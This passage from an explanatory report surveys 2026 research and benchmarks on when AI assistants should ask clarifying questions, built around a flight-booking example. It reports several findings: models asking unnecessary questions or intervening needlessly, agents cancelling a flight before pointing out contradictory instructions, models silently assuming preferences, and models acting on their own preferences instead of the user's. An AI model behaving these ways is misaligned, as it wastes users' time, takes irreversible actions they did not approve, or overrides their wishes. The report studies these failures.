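Real requests are more open-ended than the seat example, which has two possible values and one obvious question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that uses a language model to estimate each part of the calculation.

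1. The model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each one fits the conversation. REVOIR converts the scores into probabilities.
2. The model proposes an action and scores how well it would serve the user under each hypothesis. The average of these scores, weighted by the probabilities and reduced by any cost to the user, is the value of acting.
3. The model proposes several questions. For each question, it simulates the answer the user would give under each hypothesis, updates the probabilities and chooses a new action. The average score of these new actions, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
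4. If the value of asking is higher, REVOIR asks the best question and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

For the $60 seat, the hypotheses could be "pays for comfort" and "likes the aisle if it's cheap". Asking "Is the aisle worth $60?" has value because the simulated answers would lead to different bookings. "Do you prefer the front of the plane?" might also get different answers, but asking it doesn't help with this decision if they don't affect whether to buy the aisle seat.

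When the user can correct a mistake, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a second attempt to the value of acting and subtracts the effort of the correction. In the tests with corrections, it used its own uncertainty to estimate how likely the user was to correct it. If the most likely hypothesis had a probability of 60%, it set the chance of a correction at 40%.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household tasks, such as making an omelette for a user with hidden preferences like "use non-dairy milk". The table gives the share of preferences satisfied and the average number of questions. "Known users" are simulated users whose profiles the researchers had used as examples or training data.

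| Method | Known users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without example users | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with example users | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Model given the true preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples satisfied about 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned model and asked about a fifth as many questions. It had to ask all its questions before starting, while the other methods could also ask while working.

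The rule for asking doesn't explain all of this improvement. These figures come from a version of REVOIR that estimates a separate probability for each preference. Without example users, a version that treated each user's preferences as a single package satisfied only 36% of known users' preferences, with 2.2 questions. An ordinary prompted agent did equally well with 2.3 questions. Much of the gain therefore came from tracking preferences one by one, which also suits an assistant that stores the aisle seat, the meals and the fare limit separately.

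### Asking until the uncertainty is low

A common alternative is to ask until the model's uncertainty falls below a fixed threshold. With the 40% and 60% estimates, an assistant that does this would treat $15 and $60 surcharges alike, because its uncertainty about the user is the same in both cases. Other methods, such as the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), favour the questions that reduce uncertainty the most. This helps avoid generic questions, but an informative answer can still be irrelevant to the booking.

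Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared these approaches on ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has several right answers because the film has several versions. The assistant's answer was final in one setting, while a simulated user could correct it in the other. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. The two REVOIR rows differ in how many words per message the user could read and write before REVOIR applied a penalty. The information-gain row uses the larger allowance.

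| Method | Questions, answer final | Correctness | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, small allowance | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, large allowance | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Information gain minus cost | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary prompting | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

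REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it. The threshold method asked more than twice as many, since its rule doesn't account for corrections. The differences in correctness were small, and ordinary prompting did slightly better than REVOIR when corrections were possible. REVOIR's main advantage in this test was that it required less effort from the user.

Real users may correct less often than the simulated one did. Human annotators reviewed 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected and found only eight unsatisfactory. An assistant that relies on corrections may therefore learn of fewer of its mistakes than expected.

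Dong and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the flight-booking data from Lin and colleagues. GPT-4.1 saw five of a user's earlier choices, could ask questions, and then predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. With a small penalty per question, calculating the value of each question led to an average reward of 0.36 with 1.5 questions. Using a 90% confidence threshold instead led to a reward of 0.24 with 2.8 questions, and asking no questions led to 0.17. Always asking four questions also led to 0.36, so calculating their value cut the number of questions by more than half without making the choices worse.

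### When the numbers are guesses

All of these calculations use estimates. The user never told the assistant that there was a 40% chance the seat was worth $100, or that an interruption cost them $3.

Bad estimates can make the method worse than never asking. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, questions carried a high penalty, and an agent that asked none would have scored 0. The agent that calculated the value of asking still asked some and scored −0.96. With accurate probabilities and penalties, it would not have expected to gain from those questions.

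A model's stated probabilities may also differ from whatever drives its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that such gaps were common in medical diagnosis tasks but small for the strongest models. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to follow their own preferences instead of those a user specifies. A designer can limit this problem by having the model supply the estimates and an ordinary program make the comparison.

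A designer can't tell which of an assistant's estimates is wrong just by watching what it does. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains that the same choice can result from different combinations of beliefs and judgments about how bad each outcome would be. An assistant that never asks about seats may be too sure of what the user wants, or may treat interrupting them as worse than it is. If the assistant records its probabilities, the designer can check them against users' answers, for example by seeing whether users wanted the seat about 40% of the time when the assistant estimated 40%.

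Rough estimates are often good enough. If a question about the $60 seat costs $3, asking is right for any probability between 7.5% and 92.5%, so the 40% estimate could be off by 30 points without changing the decision. Small errors near the thresholds also cost little. If the true probability is 5%, asking costs the user only $1 more than acting, on average.

A simple threshold still relies on these guesses because, as Horvitz notes, even a threshold set directly by a designer or user implies values for the outcomes. Suppose an assistant acts on the more likely reading whenever it is at least 90% sure. That threshold is right for the $60 seat if a question costs the user $4, but it is right for the flight with peanuts only if a question costs $992.

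Users can supply some of the numbers. LookOut let users set the thresholds or the values that determine them, and REVOIR lets users set how many words they are willing to read and write. A travel assistant could accept an instruction such as "ask me before you spend more than $50 on a seat".

A possibility the assistant never considers is harder to deal with than a poor estimate. REVOIR used five hypotheses at a time in the question-answering test. A similar assistant interpreting "I mostly avoid peanuts" might list five degrees of dislike and no allergy, and would then find no value in asking about allergies. The designer should therefore add rare but dangerous possibilities by hand.

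## How well current models judge when to ask

Results from tests of whether language models ask at the right time seem to conflict. In one recent benchmark, the strongest models erred mostly by asking when they could have acted. In others, agents went ahead when they should have stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both kinds of benchmark and made both errors, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the conflict.

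### Asking when no answer would change the choice

*ASK, RELAX, OR ACT?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) tested models on 4,320 tasks of four types: dividing objects among people, scheduling meetings, choosing a shared apartment, and pairing members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. In each task, the model had to act, ask about a preference, ask which decision rule the group wanted to use, or relax a requirement.

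If one action is acceptable whatever the answer would be, the model should take that action without asking. If every possible answer allows some acceptable action but no single action is acceptable for all of them, the model should ask. Exact solvers, which compute the solution instead of estimating it, determined the right decision for each task.

In one example, four residents choose among four apartments and want to make the least happy resident as happy as possible. Apartment 1 wins, because nobody ranks it below third and each of the others is someone's last choice. If the model doesn't know whether the first resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3, it should still choose apartment 1, which wins either way. If it doesn't know whether that resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, it has to ask, because the answer decides which of them wins. Both cases are missing one comparison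 by the same person, so a model that asks whenever something is missing gets only the second case right.

GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91.50% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 87.25%. Of Astra's 321 errors, 303 were on the half of the tasks that called for action.

| Model | Errors when it should act | Errors when it should ask or relax |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 1% |
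| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 6% |

Models may ask some of the unnecessary questions because they fail to work out the best action. Claude got 94% of the apartment tasks and 96% of the meeting tasks right, but only about 80% of the tasks that involved assigning objects or partners to several people at once. Choosing one flight from four is more like choosing an apartment, so a travel assistant might do better than the overall figures suggest.

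The benchmark's rule also doesn't account for how much a question bothers the user. In the earlier example of aisle surcharges, the assistant would ask at $90, even though the answer was worth only $4 to the user. Under the value-of-information rule, the assistant would not ask that question if the user dislikes interruptions.

### Requests that no answer about preferences can rescue

"Relax" covers requests that are impossible as stated. In the apartment example, the residents might require a rent of at most 7,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes. No apartment meets both limits, and learning more about who prefers which apartment won't change that. The model has to propose a change, such as raising the rent limit to 10,000, which admits apartment 3, or the commute limit to 52 minutes, which admits apartment 4. The benchmark accepts either because each is the smallest change to a single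 limit that makes an apartment eligible.

Astra recognised all 720 impossible requests. The travel request is impossible in the same way if the assistant treats all four clauses as requirements. Asking "Do you prefer the aisle?" wouldn't help. Asking which condition the user would give up first could help, though the purpose of that question is to choose how to repair the request, as in the earlier tests of relaxing preferences by importance.

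### Why describing the answer changed the decision

Li, Lin and colleagues gave 2,160 of the tasks to the models again with more explicit instructions, which listed the allowed decisions and the fields that each kind of answer had to contain. In a third version, they also requested evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The facts of the tasks stayed the same.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
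|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Explicit fields | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| Explicit fields and evidence | 97.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

The table shows the share of correct decisions. The share of complete, usable answers rose much more, from 51% to 94% for Astra with explicit fields. Much of that rise came from fixing the original instructions. Under those instructions, none of Astra's 720 correct "relax" decisions passed the full check, because every answer left out a field that the wording had not clearly requested.

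The change in the decisions themselves is more surprising. A likelier explanation than better punctuation is that filling in the fields makes a model check whether the choice depends on the preference. Punctuation can't explain the change for Astra, because the checking program could read all of its answers under every version. To write a useful question about a preference, a model has to find a comparison that the choice depends on. If it finds that the same apartment wins either way, it has a reason to act. Requesting the best action under each possibility makes that check explicit.

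Two other results fit this explanation. Reminding models that they could ask or relax made little difference once the fields were explicit. A separate set of tasks used paired versions that shared features such as the affected person's ranking. On the missing-preference pairs, Astra got both versions right 44% of the time with the original instructions and 98% of the time with explicit ones.

More structure doesn't always help, though. Explicit fields made Astra slightly worse at judging whether a request was possible. When the models chose from four ready-made answers instead of writing their own, Claude's accuracy fell from 91% to 83%, and it intervened unnecessarily almost twice as often.

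Before asking the user a question, a travel assistant could, like REVOIR, work out which flight it would book after each plausible answer. If it records these choices and they are all the same flight, an ordinary program can block the question.

### Acting when a question was needed

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used matched pairs, but the 17 models it tested had tools and could change things in simulated environments. Each of the 263 pairs had a sound task and a version with one flaw, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or contradictory constraints. The agent had to refuse the flawed version or ask for clarification.

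On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best overall. It handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, but in only a third of the pairs with an ambiguous instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost as high overall and was the only model that did better on flawed tasks than on sound ones.

The 59.1% figure makes the agents look more reckless than they were. In about 18% of the runs on flawed tasks, the agent took no critical action but also failed to refuse or ask. In about 22%, it went ahead with the action. Stopping without a word is annoying for someone waiting for a booking, but it doesn't spend their money or change their existing ticket.

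Going ahead without asking can be much worse. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Across flawed tasks, the models refused or asked about as often when the task involved changing something (63%) as when it involved supplying information (62%). Designers therefore can't assume that an agent will be more careful when an action is hard to undo.

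Models also fill gaps in preferences without mentioning it. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Wang gave four models people's rankings of single items and asked which of two bundles a person would prefer. For some pairs, the ranking doesn't settle the answer, but all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. Few responses identified this as an assumption.

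A travel assistant with the same habit might know only that a user ranks an aisle seat first, a vegetarian meal second and a low fare third. It would pick a flight with just the aisle seat over one with both the meal and the low fare. It would be treating the ranking as lexicographic, though the user never said it was.

*AmbiBench* (2026), by Sun, Li and colleagues, tested phone agents on 240 tasks in 25 apps and found that they asked very little. Some instructions left out details that a simulated user would supply if asked. For example, "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app" doesn't specify the drink. The four agents that could ask recovered, on average, between 2% and 18% of the missing information. Three others had no way to ask, so their failures on these tasks don't show how well they judge when to ask.

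The benchmark also deliberately set hidden preferences that differed from an app's defaults, such as Coke Zero when the default drink was Coke. This prevents an agent from succeeding by a lucky guess, but it exaggerates how often guessing would fail in daily use, where many people want the default.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested code agents on programming problems after removing goals or technical requirements, or replacing precise terms with vague ones. GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems with the missing information restored and 9% without it. Vague terms were the hardest case, at under 7%. This suggests that treating a vague word as clear is risky, but *ClarEval* kept only problems that nobody could solve without making assumptions. "Usually" is often less harmful, because many of its readings lead to the same flight.

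Instructions in the main ClarEval tests encouraged every agent to ask for clarification, so the scores measure how well agents ask more than how willing they are to ask. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements over a conversation, while Aider, a code-editing tool running on GPT-5, recovered 40%. The software around a model may therefore affect its score as much as the choice of model does.

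### How task design can produce both errors

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on two tests give the clearest comparison. In the test by Li, Lin and colleagues, the model intervened unnecessarily more often than it failed to intervene when it should have. In AgentAbstain, it handled 90.5% of the sound tasks correctly but only 65.4% of the flawed ones. The tests differed in what was available to the model, what was hidden from it and what was penalised.

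| Test | How a model could ask | What the design encourages |
|---|---|---|
| *Ask, Relax, or Act?* | by choosing from four listed decisions, only one of which was to act | considering a question every time |
| AgentAbstain | by stopping a task and saying so | carrying on with the task |
| Hosseini and colleagues, main version | by volunteering that the answer is undetermined | giving an answer |
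| AmbiBench | through a special action, which some agents lacked | finishing the task, although guesses fail |
| ClarEval | in reply to an instruction to clarify | asking, since every problem is ambiguous |

The last column is an interpretation, but Hosseini and colleagues tested part of it directly. When they added the option "there is not enough information to decide", models recognised more of the unanswerable questions. But on one type of task, adding it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the information given determined the answer.

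How visible the flaw is also matters, but less than one might expect. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* gives the whole problem in one prompt, while an agent in AgentAbstain sometimes has to use its tools to find the flaw. In 74% of the failures on those AgentAbstain tasks, the flaw had already appeared in a tool's output, but the agent carried on.

Anthropic's guidelines for Claude treat both unresolved ambiguity and needless questions as faults, so a developer following them would need to test for both. For a travel assistant, a pair of test cases could have the same user say "I usually take an aisle seat", with a surcharge of $15 in one case and $60 in the other. If an aisle seat is worth between $20 and $100 to the user, the assistant should buy it in the first case and may need to ask in the second. If the developer counts only the pairs in which the assistant gets both cases right, an assistant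 that always asks will score poorly, and so will one that never asks.

### Training an agent on what a question adds

An agent can get a good result after asking a question that made no difference. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, avoid rewarding such questions by comparing what happens with and without them:

1. Start from a point in a conversation where the agent could ask, with a simulated user who has a hidden goal.
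2. Let the agent continue on its own several times, and average its scores. It may still ask questions of its own.
3. Go back to the same point, put a chosen question to the user, and let the agent continue with the reply. Average these scores too.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The result is the residual query value:

value of the question = average score after asking − average score without it

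A small model, called the controller, learns to predict this value. The agent learns from the same runs, becoming more likely to repeat behaviour that beat the average without the question and less likely to repeat behaviour that fell short. The cycle repeats with the updated agent. During training, the method favours questions the controller predicts will be useful, but also tries others in case those predictions are too low.

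The earlier question about the $60 seat was worth $16 only because the assistant acted on the answer. The same question is worth nothing if the agent ignores the answer or would have asked it anyway. Its value can therefore change as the agent improves, and Huang and colleagues found that scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points when they stopped updating the controller.

After training, Qwen3-4B, a small model, got the best average score in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7% on a set of travel tasks, compared with 26.7% before training and 50.5% for the next best method. On a test of whether the agent asks about vague instructions and proceeds with complete ones, it scored 84.0%, up from 65.7%. The agent still scored 59.5% on the travel tasks without the controller, keeping most of its gain, so the training had changed the agent itself as well as adding a filter.

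On one set of requests with missing information, the trained agent resolved every required point in only 35% of cases. The users were simulated, and the controller could choose only from a fixed set of topics. It asks whenever the predicted value of asking is above zero, so if the training scores don't penalize taking up the user's time, an agent could learn to ask questions that barely help.

### Rewarding when and how to ask

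CIGAsk, from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) by Li, Wu and Meng, trains a model with three rewards. The first is for a correct final answer. The second measures how much the user's reply helped:

information reward = 0.3 × [log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)]

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the reward is 0.3 × log 3, or about 0.33. If the user only repeats the original request, the reward is close to zero. A frozen copy of the model supplies these probabilities, because otherwise the model being trained would score its own questions. When Li, Wu and Meng tried that, the final answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

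The third reward depends on whether people had labelled the request as ambiguous.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Based on these numbers alone, asking is the better choice whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third. The training method rescales rewards among attempts at the same request, which may weaken the incentive to ask.

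The next table shows how each reward affected a seven-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for correct answers | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
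| Correct answers and information | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Correct answers and the ambiguity reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity reward had the larger effect on how often the model asked, and the information reward made its answers after a question more accurate. Together they gave the best score, but also the most unnecessary questions. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, the fully trained model would ask a question for roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. The answer score doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, though users would mind them.

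Labels are a particular problem for hedged preferences. Someone labelling requests might reasonably mark every "usually" as ambiguous, and CIGAsk's third reward would then train the assistant to ask about a $15 seat that the user would buy under any plausible reading of the preference. CLEAT's comparison would give that question no value. CLEAT's reward is therefore the better starting point for a travel assistant, if the score includes a penalty for each question.

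### What to ask about "usually"

Even when a model asks at the right time, its question can be useless. In one of CIGAsk's examples, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. The trained model asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and finds the right figure.

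Asking "How often is 'usually'?" has a similar weakness, since a frequency doesn't show what the user would pay. If the assistant is undecided between flights B and C, the reply "About 70% of the time" doesn't help it choose.

A better question is "Would you like B, with an aisle seat for $320, or C, with a window seat for $290?" Either answer settles the booking. If the assistant thought the two flights equally likely to be right, a clear answer would raise the probability of booking the right one from one half to one, while learning the percentage would leave it at one half. CIGAsk's information reward would be about 0.2 for asking about the flights and zero for asking for the percentage.

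Huang and colleagues make the same point with two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. To choose between them, an agent needs to ask when the user has to arrive, not which airline they prefer. Earlier interviews found that some travellers work out what they want by looking at concrete plans, so a question that names the options also suits them.

AmbiBench counts a question as faulty if it asks the user to choose without giving any options, repeats an earlier question, asks about something outside the user's requirements, or seeks permission for a routine step such as pressing a button. An assistant that avoided these four faults would rarely ask a user to define "usually".

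A user who picks B over C has shown that the aisle is worth the extra $30 on this trip, but not that they would pay $60, or pay anything extra when flying with their daughter. They may also want neither flight, so the assistant should allow that answer. None of these studies compared the two wordings with real users, so the case for the concrete choice is based on what each answer would let the assistant do.

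The number of turns a model takes to clarify requirements also matters. In ClarEval, GPT5-Coder tended to put related questions in one message and needed about 1.5 turns on average to settle each requirement it recovered. Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4, often because it detected a second gap only after the user had filled the first. Li, Wu and Chang also calculated a score that gives a requirement 1 point if it is settled in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.365 and the newer Qwen3-Coder 0.456, although both recovered about 64% of the missing requirements.

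A travel assistant can ask "Flight B or C?" and "Will you check a bag?" together if the bag fee is the same on both flights. It should ask separately when one answer could make the other question pointless. For example, it should find out whether the $300 includes the hotel before asking the user to choose a flight.
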